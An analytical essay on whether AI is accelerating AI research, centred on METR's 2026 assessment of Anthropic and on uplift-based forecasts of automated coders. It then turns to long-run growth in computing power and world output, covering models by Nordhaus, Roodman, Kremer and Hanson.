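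| $r$ | Length of each doubling compared with the last | Time for a 32-fold gain |
|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 35% longer | 6.2 years |
| 1 | The same | 3.2 years |
| 1.5 | 21% shorter | 2.1 years |
| 2 | 29% shorter | 1.8 years |

In the *AI 2027* forecast's superexponential curve, each doubling of the time horizon takes 10% less time than the last. This corresponds to an $r$ of about 1.2 if time horizons double whenever efficiency does.

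Researchers also need computing power to test their ideas, and AI labour can't fully replace it. A common way to include this is a Cobb-Douglas function, which economists use to combine two inputs. If $L$ is labour and $E$ is computing power for experiments, then

$$\frac{dR}{dt} \propto L^{\alpha}E^{1-\alpha}$$

where $\alpha$, between 0 and 1, is the importance of labour. With $E$ fixed and $L$ proportional to $A$, research effort grows in proportion to $R^{\alpha r}$, so progress accelerates only if $\alpha r$ exceeds 1. If labour and experiments are equally important, $r$ has to exceed 2.

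Feedback too weak for that can still raise the pace. Suppose computing power for experiments keeps growing at a rate $g_E$. The growth rate of efficiency, $g_A$, then settles where

$$g_A = r\bigl(\alpha g_A + (1-\alpha)g_E\bigr), \qquad g_A = \frac{r(1-\alpha)g_E}{1-\alpha r}$$

With a constant human workforce and no AI labour, the first term in the bracket would be missing. The feedback therefore multiplies the growth rate by $1/(1-\alpha r)$. If $r$ is 1.2 and $\alpha$ is 0.5, software progress speeds up to 2.5 times its old rate and then stays there. A company that has doubled its rate of progress could be either at the start of runaway acceleration or most of the way to a new steady rate.

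The Cobb-Douglas function favours AI labour, because it assumes that enough labour can make up for any shortage of experiments. If some experiments have no substitute, extra AI researchers would eventually be left waiting for results. Developers must also train a new model before they benefit from most improvements. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) added this delay to the AI Futures Project's model, which lowered the model's estimated chance of very fast acceleration.

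### METR's study of Anthropic

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examines how much AI was speeding up research at the company. From 12 August to 29 October 2026, METR staff studied test scores for unreleased models, staff surveys, records of training compute and headcount, and spending on AI agents. They also interviewed about 15 Anthropic employees. KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* reports that METR accepts no payment for such work, though AI companies give it free use of their models.

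The main measure was AECI, Anthropic's own version of the ECI. Since October 2025, the scores of Anthropic's models have risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. In one year the company made about as much progress on the index as in the previous two years. Most of the METR staff on the project concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. They would not be surprised if the true figure was nearer 1.3 or 3.

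METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. It guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the present acceleration, but thinks other causes probably played a large part in late 2025. If AI caused 80% of an increase from 1 to 1.9, it alone raised the pace to

$$1 + 0.8 \times 0.9 \approx 1.7$$

times the old rate. Staff told METR that AI mostly helps as an assistant and makes few fully autonomous contributions, though METR saw signs that autonomous work would soon matter more.

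Readers can't check most of this. Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information, and METR says the redactions removed more than half of the evidence it found most informative. Cotra (2026) says in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that the redactions include the reasons for attributing most of the acceleration to AI. Cotra, who made the forecast from biological anchors, now works at METR but took no part in the study and hasn't seen the full version. The 1.9 comes with a stated measure and an interval, but outsiders must take the 80% judgement on trust.

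Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, defended the redactions in a reply quoted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check, but said the details were commercially sensitive and could help other developers go faster. He wrote that many of METR's conclusions matched his own, though it was hard to say exactly how much AI was speeding up the research. Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public at the time, so it had a financial interest in how investors saw its progress.

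Anthropic's own published estimates were lower than METR's 1.9. Zvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* reports that the system card for Claude Opus 5.5, the technical document released with the model in September, gave a speed-up of at least 1.5. The card for a smaller model, Haiku 5.5, gave 1.7. According to Infobae, METR said its figure was higher because it included newer models that Anthropic hadn't released. The estimates are compatible, since the interval around METR's figure includes both of the lower numbers.

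Anthropic was more cautious in public than in private about how much AI was speeding up research. Its public risk report in August said AI was making research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) describes a private version with a central estimate just below 2. In that version, Anthropic said the estimate was more likely too high than too low, but that a speed-up above 2 was plausible. METR used figures from the private version to calculate that one leading indicator implied a speed-up of 1.97. According to KSL, METR said the public report "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring".

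The factor of 2 matters because Anthropic's safety policy treats it as a warning threshold. According to Cotra, the company reaches the threshold when overall progress is twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much to research, and AI is a plausible cause. Anthropic told investors in early November that it "may imminently meet" this condition. Cotra thinks it already has. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) considers it plausible that the company's mid-July models had crossed the threshold, though METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from those models was low.

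Twice the fastest earlier rate is a higher standard than twice the average rate from March 2024 to October 2025. Whether Anthropic has met the higher standard depends on whether that period was typical.

### Other explanations for the faster pace

METR warns that Anthropic's growth between 2023 and 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make any later pace look like an acceleration. When METR included models from other developers, the speed-up fell from 1.9 to 1.4. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports two explanations from METR for the difference. The index may have understated the ability of Anthropic's earlier models, or Anthropic may tune its models to the tests less than other developers do.

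If the index underrated the earlier models, part of the measured acceleration would come from that error. A company that starts behind its rivals can also improve unusually fast by adopting methods they have already shown to work, but this faster growth ends when it reaches the frontier. On the other hand, combining developers could hide a real acceleration at Anthropic if its rivals have benefited less from AI. The 1.4 is therefore a reason to doubt the 1.9 but not a direct replacement for it, because the two figures measure different things. If AI caused 80% of a 1.4-fold speed-up, it would have contributed a factor of 1.3, rather than the 1.7 implied by a 1.9-fold speed-up.

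Other choices in the analysis matter about as much. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, notes that the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how METR analysed the tests. An estimate of 1.1 would mean almost no acceleration.

A single large jump in ability could also look like a faster rate of progress. Forecasting AI Futures' *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* examined the jump that came with Claude Mythos Preview in early 2026. One possible explanation was that Anthropic had used more computing power than its trend implied, since leaked information described Mythos as part of a new, larger class of model. In that case, the next models should have improved at closer to the old rate. Another possible explanation was that Anthropic had tuned the model to its internal tests.

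If the index normally rises 10 points a year and one exceptional model adds 9 more, growth that year is 1.9 times the usual rate even if nothing else has changed. Only later models can show whether the new rate is 19 points a year or still 10. Zvi thinks the public models alone could fit a jump at Mythos followed by growth at the old rate, but that the unreleased models rule this out. Three recent unreleased models finished training between July and October, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* Three more data points above the old trend are fairly good evidence against a single jump, but outsiders can't test these models, and even METR didn't have unrestricted access to them.

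Growing budgets are another possible cause. METR ruled out faster growth in training compute, but bigger budgets can also pay for more researchers, experiments, training tasks and computing power per answer. Epoch AI notes that when AI progress sped up with the first reasoning models, developers were using more reinforcement learning and more computing power per answer at the same time, which makes their effects hard to separate. METR had data on several of these inputs at Anthropic and still favoured AI assistance as the main cause. Its comparison of the possible causes is mostly redacted, so readers can't tell how much stronger the case for AI assistance was.

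METR's estimate might also be too low, because some growth rates at Anthropic had risen further in the most recent data, and gains on the index have sometimes understated gains in practical usefulness. But the index favours tasks with checkable answers, so a doubled pace of progress on it doesn't show that AI is improving twice as fast at judging arguments or choosing research questions.

AI is probably speeding up research at Anthropic. It is much less clear whether AI has raised the pace of progress by 30% or 70%, and nobody has published an equally detailed outside study of another developer. Across the industry, the Epoch curves that predict best show a single speed-up when reasoning models arrived and a steady rate since, which fits 30% better than 70%.

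### How much faster researchers would have to work

A doubled pace of overall progress requires more than a doubling of researchers' output, because better algorithms are only one source of progress. Say that algorithms normally contribute a share $s$ of progress and growth in training compute contributes the rest. If compute keeps growing at its old rate, then raising overall progress by a factor $m$ requires algorithms to improve faster by a factor of

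$$1 + \frac{m-1}{s}$$

Epoch AI's growth rates imply that $s$ is about 40%, so algorithms would have to improve 3.5 times as fast to double overall progress. Cotra estimates 2.5 to 3 times, then widens the range to 2 to 3 times because the size and causes of the speed-up are uncertain.

Labour is in turn only one input to better algorithms. Cotra models progress with a Cobb-Douglas function that gives labour and experiments equal weight. Progress then rises with the square root of labour, so labour has to increase by the square of the speed-up in algorithms, or 4 to 9 times. She raises the estimate to about 10 because faster research also uses up the easy discoveries sooner, so researchers have to keep speeding up to maintain the new pace. An uplift of 10 means that each researcher gets ten days of work done in a day, not that there are ten times as many researchers, who would get in each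 other's way.

In informal polls, Anthropic staff who used the company's best internal model said on average that it made them about 12 times as productive, twice the gain they had reported with Claude Mythos 5 a few months earlier. Cotra finds it striking that this is similar to her own calculation. METR treats the polls as very weak evidence, because people put little effort into their answers and a company doesn't necessarily speed up as much as its individual employees do.

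| Overall speed-up due to AI | Required speed-up in algorithms | Required labour uplift |
|---|---|---|
| 1.3 | 1.75 | 3 |
| 1.7 | 2.75 | 8 |
| 2 | 3.5 | 12 |

These values use $s = 40\%$ and leave out Cotra's allowance for easy discoveries running out. An overall speed-up of 2 happens to give the 12 that staff reported, but 1.3 gives only 3. The calculation can therefore confirm the polls only if METR's higher figure is right, and the polls are too weak to confirm that figure.

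Earlier surveys had similar problems. Todd's *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* says that Anthropic's researchers reported a median gain of 2 times from Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026, and later an average gain of 4 times from Mythos Preview. Todd found the rise impressive but doubted that the gains were so large, because a METR study had shown that programmers greatly overestimate how much AI helps them. METR (2026) reviewed the survey evidence in Anthropic's February risk report and criticised the small sample, the framing and the coarse answer options. Anthropic had also counted a missing answer as a negative one.

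Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* defines a fourfold productivity gain as one that would leave Anthropic indifferent between keeping its AI systems and having all its technical staff work four times as fast without AI. The speedup would apply to meetings and thinking as well as programming. The essay describes a gain this large as very unlikely for Mythos.

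Measures of output are also inconclusive. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that the company's engineers each contributed 8 times as many lines of code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as before, but that this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. METR's controlled study of software developers found that AI made them only 1.04 to 1.2 times as fast. METR thought this estimate was too low, because developers who expected AI to help were less likely to take part. The true speedup in programming is probably between that estimate and those from the staff surveys, which is a very wide range.

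### From uplift to a forecast date

In August 2026 the AI Futures Project began to use uplift for forecasting. Its earlier method relied on METR's time horizons and required guessing which horizon would let a company do without human programmers. Lifland and colleagues found this unsatisfactory because the right horizon might be infinite and because forecasters disagreed about the shape of the curve.

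Their simplest alternative extrapolates $u - 1$, where $u$ is the speed-up that AI gives to programmers. Subtracting 1 leaves only the part due to AI, since an uplift of 1 means that AI is no help at all. If $u - 1$ doubles every $T$ months, it reaches a target uplift $u^*$ after

$$t = T\log_2\frac{u^* - 1}{u - 1}$$

months. The target is an "automated coder", the point at which a company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for programming. Daniel Kokotajlo, the most bullish of the group, used an uplift of 2 in August 2026, a doubling time of 5 months and a target of 20. This gives

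$$5 \times \log_2\frac{19}{1} \approx 21\text{ months}$$

or May 2028. Raising the target from 20 to 32, the median in the group's full model, adds less than four months. The starting uplift matters much more.

| Uplift in August 2026 | Doubling every 5 months | Doubling every 3.5 months |
|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | May 2029 | July 2028 |
| 2 | May 2028 | November 2027 |
| 4 | September 2027 | May 2027 |

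The first row uses the highest result from METR's study of developers, and the last uses the average from Anthropic's survey. The date therefore moves by 14 to 20 months depending on how much AI is assumed to help now.

The doubling times also come partly from staff surveys, in which the reported uplift rose from 1.25 to 4 in seven months, so $u - 1$ doubled about every two months. Lifland and colleagues lengthened this to 3.5 months because Mythos was above Anthropic's usual trend, and Kokotajlo chose 5 months partly out of respect for colleagues who thought growth was slower. Consistent exaggeration by staff would affect the doubling time much less than the starting point. If the true uplifts were the square roots of the reported ones, they would have risen from 1.12 to 2, and the doubling time would be 2.3 months instead of 2. The doubling time would be seriously wrong only if the exaggeration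 had been growing, which is possible because enthusiasm for AI agents has grown so fast at the company.

The group's forecasts moved earlier throughout 2026. Each date in the next table is the median forecast for an automated coder, assuming that developers go as fast as they technically can.

| Forecast | Kokotajlo | Lifland | Halstead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before April 2026 | Late 2029 | Early 2032 | |
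| April 2026 | Mid-2028 | Mid-2030 | |
| August 2026 | November 2027 | January 2030 | January 2029 |

The April change came mainly from time horizons. Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026), in *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, adopted METR's newer tasks and shortened their estimated doubling time from 5.5 months to 4 or 4.5. Kokotajlo also cut the 80% horizon he thought necessary from three years to one because Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him. At 4 months per doubling, lowering this threshold brought the date forward by about 6 months, independent of any change in the trend.

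The medians of the August forecasts hide wide uncertainty. Lifland gave a 10% chance that an automated coder would arrive before June 2027 and a 10% chance that it would arrive after October 2070. The group was encouraged that forecasts based on time horizons, uplift and company revenue all gave similar dates, but its forecasters chose many of the thresholds and growth rates by judgement, so the three methods could share the same bias.

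### The forecast of 10 November

METR's study led Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) to change their view within days, in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*. They took the study to mean that AI was progressing 1.7 times as fast, about five months ahead of the *AI 2027* scenario. All of them now expected a superhuman AI researcher in 2027, provided that nobody deliberately slowed development by much. They gave a 35–65% chance that AI would be better than top human experts at virtually all tasks by the end of that year.

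This milestone is harder to reach than an automated coder, because research also requires good judgement about what to try. In August, Kokotajlo had given a superhuman AI researcher only a 50% chance of arriving before 2029. A system that met the definition would surpass people at most of the analytical work in AI research, including some that no program can check.

The group used several methods.

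| Method | Date for a superhuman AI researcher |
|---|---|
| AI Futures Model, assuming a 1.7-fold speed-up now | February 2027 |
| Straight-line extrapolation of research taste | July or September 2027 |
| Uplift gained per ECI point | July or December 2027 |
| Share of Anthropic's research at each level of automation | Late 2027 |
| Self-reported labour uplift | Mid-2028 |

"Research taste" is skill at choosing which ideas and experiments to pursue. The group also cites a simple model by Tom Davidson that predicts superintelligence in about a year, but only if better software alone can keep accelerating progress, which is the point in dispute.

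The agreement between these dates is weaker evidence than it looks, because every method relies on METR's estimate for Anthropic, Anthropic's own data or its staff's reports. The group also names METR's report as its biggest reason for changing its forecasts. If Anthropic is unusual, or if the speed-up is smaller than 1.7, most of the dates will be too early.

Even under Kokotajlo's assumptions, the group's own model had put the chance of a speed-up of 1.7 or more by November below 4%. To get the February 2027 date, the group kept only the simulated futures that matched METR's estimate. Those were the model's most extreme futures, and they naturally continued at an extreme pace. When the group also required a speed-up of 1.2 in May, the forecast moved later, because a rise from 1.2 to 1.7 by November is slower growth than was typical in the futures selected on the November figure alone.

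When a model gives a measurement such a low probability, either the model is wrong or the measurement is too high. Lifland and colleagues looked mainly for faults in the model and reached no firm conclusions. They had good reason to revise the model, but METR's estimate is also very imprecise. A forecaster who had trusted the model in August should probably have estimated a speed-up somewhat below 1.7.

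A rough calculation shows how much depends on this. Suppose AI made progress 1.2 times as fast in May and 1.7 times as fast in November. The extra pace rose from 0.2 to 0.7, or 3.5-fold in six months, which is 12.25-fold in a year. If that growth continued, the amount of progress over the next year, measured in years at the old pace, would be

$$\int_0^1\left(1 + 0.7 \times 12.25^{\,t}\right)dt = 1 + 0.7\times\frac{11.25}{\ln 12.25} \approx 4.1$$

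If the speed-up in November was 1.3, the extra pace grew only 1.5-fold in six months, and the same calculation gives 1.5 years of progress instead of 4.1. This change in the November figure is well within METR's uncertainty, but it is enough to change the result from a year that would overturn most forecasts to a year of moderately fast progress. Cotra's warning that simple extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year assumes that the acceleration keeps compounding. METR saw no major bottleneck that would prevent further progress in the next 12 months, but it wasn't confident because its understanding of the bottlenecks had changed several times during the study.

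The forecast also depends on AI improving quickly at research judgement. In the median simulation that matched METR's estimate, AI already had the research taste of a median researcher in September 2026. That is hard to reconcile with reports from OpenAI, where staff still considered people better at choosing research directions, or with METR's test in which models designed evaluations that its researchers found useless. AI might speed up research a great deal by doing the programming and analysis while people choose the projects. In that case the speed-up METR measured would be real, but it would be weaker evidence of how soon a company could do without those people.

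Forecasters who combine this evidence with a trend in time horizons should also avoid counting it twice. The latest doubling time, 3.6 months, already reflects whatever help AI gave to the people who built the newest models, so dividing it by 1.7 would be a mistake. Only further growth in AI's contribution would make horizons double faster than they do now.

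## Economic output and computing power over the long run

Some economists think world output accelerated for thousands of years through a feedback like the one between better AI and faster AI research. In their account, larger populations had more ideas, and those ideas let the world support still more people. Estimates of world output go back to the Stone Age and estimates of computing power to the middle of the 19th century, so forecasters can compare the recent pace with both. Both sets of early figures are rough, but that matters much less for computing.

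### Computing since 1850

Nordhaus (2007), in *Two Centuries of Productivity Growth in Computing*, collected prices and speeds for 253 computing devices. He measured computing power relative to a person working by hand, who takes about 7 seconds to add two five-digit numbers and 80 seconds to multiply them. He rated the earliest machines mainly by how long they took to add and later ones by standard tests of harder tasks, then linked the measures into a single index.

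Between 1850 and 2006, computing power grew about 2 trillion-fold. The computing that an inflation-adjusted dollar could buy grew 7 trillion-fold, and the computing that an hour's wages could buy grew 73 trillion-fold.

Nearly all of this growth came after the Second World War began. The best mechanical calculators of the 1920s and 1930s gave perhaps a tenfold gain over a skilled clerk. Using a statistical test, Nordhaus dates the break in the trend to 1944, when engineers were moving from mechanical calculators to electronic computers with stored programs, though he can't rule out neighbouring years. His estimates of how fast the price of computing fell imply these doubling times.

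| Period | Time for computing per dollar to double |
|---|---|
| Before 1945 | More than a century |
| 1945–1955 | 18 months |
| 1955–1965 | 20 months |
| 1965–1975 | 23 months |
| 1975–1985 | 39 months |
| 1985–1995 | 11 months |
| 1995–2006 | 14 months |

The estimate for the years before 1945 is so small that it could be zero. After 1945 the pace was always fast but varied widely. Extending the 1975–1985 trend would have predicted an 8-fold gain over the next ten years, but the actual gain was about 1,700-fold. Nordhaus couldn't explain the slower progress of the 1960s and 1970s.

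To estimate the speed of calculation by hand, Nordhaus used his own tests and a 1909 booklet from Burroughs, which made adding machines and claimed that a clerk with one worked six times as fast. For the abacus, he used a report of a 1946 contest in Tokyo, in which a Japanese champion beat the US Army's best operator of an electric calculator. Because champions are much faster than most users, he also looked at the speeds required by Japanese licensing exams, which suggested that an ordinary abacus user was only about 10% faster than someone using pen and paper. He found usable data on 32 technologies from before 1940 and considered 12 of them reasonably reliable.

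Estimates for the same early machine differ by up to a factor of three. An error that large could mean the gain before the war was threefold or thirtyfold rather than tenfold, but either would still be much slower than the later pace. The break in the trend is therefore well supported, even though the data before it are poor.

Epoch AI currently estimates that the performance per dollar of AI chips grows 1.49-fold each year, doubling every 21 months. That is slower than in the last two decades of Nordhaus's data and about the same as in the 1950s and 1960s, although the two measures cover different hardware.

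This gain contributed surprisingly little to economic growth. Nordhaus explains that an input's contribution depends on its share of the economy as well as its rate of improvement. Computers, software and office equipment were 0.1% of American capital in 1945 and only 2.3% in 2000. As computing became cheaper, people also used it for less valuable tasks. Faster machines haven't guaranteed faster growth in output per worker even within computing-related industries. *Progress of computing* (2023) cites an estimate that productivity growth in Britain's information and communication sector more than halved between 1998–2007 and 2008–2019.

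### Estimating ancient output

Nobody recorded world output in 5000 BCE, so Roodman (2020), in *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate*, built a series by multiplying estimates of population and income per person.

Roodman's population figures from 10,000 BCE to 1400 come from a 1978 atlas by McEvedy and Jones, and three figures for earlier dates come from a 1960 magazine article by Edward Deevey. Published estimates of ancient population rarely differ by more than 30%, but researchers copied and adjusted each other's numbers, so the agreement is weak evidence that the estimates are right. Roodman kept Deevey's figures because he found nothing clearly better. One later alternative to them gives half a million people, but the population density and land area in the same paper imply almost 10 million.

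Income estimates are even more uncertain. The economic historian Angus Maddison estimated income for the years 1, 1000, 1500 and several later dates. For 10,000 BCE and before, Roodman assumed bare subsistence, which he put at $400 a year in 1990 prices. To fill the gaps before 1500, he assumed income rose and fell with population. As a result, income in his series falls slightly after the Black Death, although historians think it rose in Europe. Nearly all the ancient growth in output in his series comes from population growth.

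The next table gives the average doubling time that his figures imply for each period.

| Period | Doubling time of world output |
|---|---|
| 10,000–5000 BCE | 15,000 years |
| 5000–1000 BCE | 1,200 years |
| 1000 BCE–1 CE | 550 years |
| 1–1000 | 1,600 years |
| 1000–1500 | 420 years |
| 1500–1820 | 220 years |
| 1820–1913 | 49 years |
| 1913–1950 | 39 years |
| 1950–1973 | 14 years |
| 1973–2019 | 21 years |

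Growth sped up in most periods but slowed in two, the first millennium and the decades since 1973.

### More people, more ideas

Kremer (1993), in *Population Growth and Technological Change*, explained the acceleration with a model in which population and technology drive each other. Let $P$ be population, $A$ the level of technology and $Y$ output. Land is fixed, so adding workers raises output less than proportionally:

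$$Y = AP^{\alpha}, \qquad 0 < \alpha < 1$$

The model's second assumption comes from Thomas Malthus. Whenever income per person rises above subsistence, population grows until income is back at its old level, $\bar{y}$. Setting $Y/P = \bar{y}$ gives

$$P^{1-\alpha} = \frac{A}{\bar{y}}$$

so population grows $1/(1-\alpha)$ times as fast as technology. The third assumption is that everyone is equally likely to have a useful idea, and that everyone can use an idea once somebody has had it. Technology then grows at a rate $cP$, proportional to the number of people. Putting the assumptions together,

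$$\frac{1}{P}\frac{dP}{dt} = \frac{c}{1-\alpha}P$$

The larger the population, the higher its percentage growth rate. Because income per person stays constant, output grows in the same way.

Kremer supported this with a natural experiment. At the end of the last ice age, rising seas cut off the Americas, Australia, Tasmania and tiny Flinders Island from the Old World and from each other. If larger populations produce more ideas, the larger regions should have been more advanced by the time Europeans reached the other four. The Old World had advanced furthest, followed by the Americas, and the people of Flinders Island had died out. This evidence doesn't depend on ancient growth rates, but it covers only five regions, which also differed in their crops and animals.

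The general form of such a feedback is

$$\frac{dY}{dt} = aY^{1+b}$$

where $b$ measures how strongly growth depends on size. If $b$ is zero, growth is exponential. Kremer's model has $b = 1$, the simple hyperbola that also describes the most basic AI feedback. To solve the equation for any positive $b$, divide both sides by $Y^{1+b}$ and integrate from time zero, when output is $Y_0$:

$$\frac{Y_0^{-b} - Y^{-b}}{b} = at, \qquad Y = \left(Y_0^{-b} - abt\right)^{-1/b}$$

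The bracket shrinks steadily and reaches zero at a finite time, when output becomes infinite:

$$t_s = \frac{Y_0^{-b}}{ab} = \frac{1}{b\,g_0}$$

Here $g_0 = aY_0^b$ is the growth rate at time zero. The time left until output becomes infinite therefore depends only on the present growth rate and the strength of the feedback, $b$. If output grows 4% a year and $b$ is 0.5, the formula predicts infinite output in 50 years. Each doubling takes $2^{-b}$ times as long as the one before, or 29% less time when $b = 0.5$.

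In 1960, von Foerster, Mora and Amiot fitted this equation to 2,000 years of population estimates and calculated that world population would become infinite on Friday 13 November 2026. With $b$ close to 1, their curve implied that population would be growing by about 13% a year in 2019, but it was growing by 1.1%.

### Roodman's random version

A smooth curve treats history as if it could have gone only one way. Roodman added chance, so that a plague might delay an invention by centuries and change everything that follows. His equation for output is

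$$dY = \left(sY^{1+B} + \delta Y\right)dt + \sigma\sqrt{Y \cdot Y^{1+B}}\,dW$$

The term with $s$ is the feedback, with $B$ in place of $b$. The term with $\delta$ lets output decay or grow at a fixed rate. The term with $dW$ adds a random shock at each instant, and these shocks are larger when the economy is larger.

Roodman estimated that $B$ is 0.55, with a standard error of 0.05, using data since 10,000 BCE with one value per decade after 1950. Starting from the output of 2019, half of the model's possible futures reach infinity by 2047. In the model, the chance that output never reaches infinity is about $10^{-69}$. Starting the data a million years ago or using yearly values after 1950 gives median dates between 2041 and 2073. Raising or lowering all the early data by their estimated margins of error moves the median date by only three or four years.

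The model fits recent growth badly, despite the apparent precision of its date. With Roodman's estimates, the feedback term implies that world output should have grown by about 7% in 2019. It grew by 2.9% that year and has grown by an average of 3.7% a year since 2000. Starting the formula for $t_s$ from 3.7% moves the date from the mid-2040s to around 2070. The 2047 date depends partly on the assumption that growth will immediately return to a rate well above the present one.

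Roodman also tested whether the model could predict each period from earlier data alone. Most of the early fits failed because there were too few observations, but the test worked from about 1500. Output was higher than the model predicted in the first century of the Industrial Revolution and has been lower since 1960. Successive errors tend to go in the same direction, as Farmer and Lafond also found for technology costs. The model can't explain this pattern because it treats shocks as independent.

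The forecast date has also moved later. With data ending in 2000, Roodman's median date was 2031. Adding the next 19 years of data moved it to 2047, so the predicted date was only three years closer than it had been in 2000.

The model does worse on other series. For population alone, the median date is 2175. For income per person, the fitted model is so explosive that half of its simulated histories reach infinity by about 6800 BCE. When Roodman fitted the model to a million years of output, it implied a 98% chance that humanity would never take off. He attributes some of these failures to the model's single variable, which can't represent population holding income down for thousands of years.

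Roodman takes the result as a sign that the world economy is less stable than two centuries of fairly steady growth suggest, not as a prediction of infinite output, which physics rules out. Output might grow far faster than economists expect, with AI the most likely cause, or it might collapse. In one of his simulations, production uses up natural resources, and output rises sharply and then falls to zero. This interpretation doesn't support a forecast for any particular year.

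### Steady acceleration or separate jumps?

The same history can also look like a few long periods of exponential growth with sudden changes between them. *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes* (Hanson, 2000) fits three such "growth modes" to two million years of world output. In Hanson's estimates, output doubled every 224,000 years under hunting and gathering, every 909 years under farming, and every 6.3 years under industry.

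Output grew about 250 times as fast under farming as under foraging, and about 140 times as fast under industry as under farming. If another mode of growth brought a jump of similar size, output would double every 9 to 16 days. Hanson thought the pattern weakly suggested that such a mode could begin within a century, because each earlier mode had multiplied output by a few hundred before the next one took over. By Roodman's figures, output has grown about 100-fold since 1820. At its 2000–2019 growth rate, it would reach 300 times the 1820 level around 2050.

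This is an extrapolation from two transitions, and it depends on a growth rate that the world has never sustained. Even in the boom of 1950–1973, output took 14 years to double. In Hanson's model the present economy is still a mixture of farming and industry, so growth should keep rising towards the industrial rate, but it has slowed since 1973. The earlier *Long-Run Growth Trends* (Hanson, 1998) put the industrial doubling time at 15 years and the next mode's at one month to four years.

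Hanson's forecast has more in common with Roodman's than it seems. If every growth mode brings the same total growth but runs 100 times as fast as the last, each lasts only a hundredth as long, and an endless series of modes would finish at a finite date. The important difference is that under Roodman's steady feedback the growth rate should rise continuously, while under Hanson's separate modes it can stay level for centuries and then jump without warning.

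Nielsen (2016), in *Mathematical Analysis of the Historical Economic Growth*, argues that there were no jumps in economic growth. He plotted one divided by world output, which turns a simple hyperbola into a straight line. Maddison's estimates for 1000 to 1955 lie close to a line that reaches zero in 1972, which implies infinite output in that year. Growth fell below the curve from about 1955. He concludes that the Industrial Revolution had no effect on the trend.

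That conclusion is too strong. His curve gives output of about $2.0 trillion for 1913, while Roodman's version of Maddison's data has nearly $2.8 trillion. A 40% gap is hard to see in a plot of reciprocals once output is large. The data are also above the curve, as they would be after a jump, and Roodman's model had the same problem with that century.

Ben Garfinkel's essay *Does economic history point toward a singularity* raises the more basic objection that the ancient data are too weak to distinguish steady acceleration from a few separate jumps. In both accounts, growth was very slow 10,000 years ago and is fast now. They differ on whether growth kept speeding up during the millennia of farming in between, as steady feedback implies but Hanson's farming mode does not.

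Estimates of output in the first millennium are too uncertain to show whether growth sped up or slowed down. In Roodman's series, output grew by 0.04% a year between the years 1 and 1000. He uses a margin of error of 75% either way for population in the year 1. If output that year was 75% lower than his estimate, it grew by 0.18% a year over the millennium, faster than in the thousand years before, and if it was 75% higher, output shrank. The slow first millennium is one of the main pieces of evidence against steady acceleration, so the poor data weaken the case against it as well as the case for it.

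In what appears to be his reply to the essay, Roodman concedes that the data are so bad that sophisticated mathematics may add little to a verbal debate. Garfinkel's objection seems right about the shape of the curve, but it doesn't cast doubt on the overall acceleration. Output doubled about every 1,550 years between 10,000 BCE and 1500 CE and about every 64 years since, and a twofold error at either end of the farming era couldn't account for the difference.

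### Falling fertility breaks the feedback

Better data are available for the past 60 years, when the feedback between people and ideas has weakened. In Kremer's model, extra income leads to a larger population, but as the world became much richer, the average number of children per woman fell from 4.97 in the early 1950s to 2.47 in the late 2010s. Population growth peaked at about 2.1% a year around 1970 and has since fallen by half.

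One explanation, which Roodman takes from the economist Oded Galor, is that new technology made education more valuable, so parents had fewer children and spent more on each. New ideas still raise incomes, but higher incomes no longer lead to a larger population that could come up with more ideas.

The equation for growth then changes. Suppose, as in the model of AI research, that each doubling of research effort yields $r$ doublings of technology. If research effort grows only as fast as population, at a rate $n$ that no longer depends on output, technology grows at the rate

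$$g_A = rn$$

Growth is exponential while $n$ is constant, and it slows if $n$ falls. Davidson (2021) argues in *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth* that the loss of this feedback explains why income per person in the richest countries has grown at a steady rate for 150 years, even though world output had accelerated for 10,000 years.

Roodman finds the long acceleration of economic growth easier to explain than the steady growth that followed. American population growth fell from 2.9% a year in the 1820s to 0.7% in the 2010s, yet income per person kept growing by an average of 1.7% a year. If population growth were the only source of new research effort, income growth should have slowed much more.

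The break also limits what we can learn about this century from ancient history. AI Impacts' *Historical economic growth trends* points out that doubling times much shorter than 10 to 20 years would require radical changes in fertility, unless machines could substitute for human labour. If they could, a richer economy could again produce more researchers, by building computers instead of raising children. The old feedback makes that scenario easier to understand, but we can't use it to predict when machines will be good enough to do this work.

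### The rising cost of Moore's law

American growth could stay steady partly because research effort grew faster than the population. *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom, Jones and colleagues, 2020) measures how much more effort was needed. It counts researchers by dividing research spending by the wages of skilled workers, then compares that number with the growth their research produced.

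The best-known example in "Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?" is Moore's law, the doubling of the number of transistors on a chip every two years. Maintaining that pace in the 2010s took more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. Research effort therefore doubled about once a decade while the transistor count kept growing at the same percentage rate. If progress is proportional to effort, a research staff the size of the one in the early 1970s would have doubled the transistor count of 2010s chips only every 36 years.

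A straight line on a logarithmic chart can depend on a fast-growing input that the chart doesn't show. Someone forecasting transistor counts in 1975 was also forecasting, perhaps without realising it, that companies would keep expanding their research for decades.

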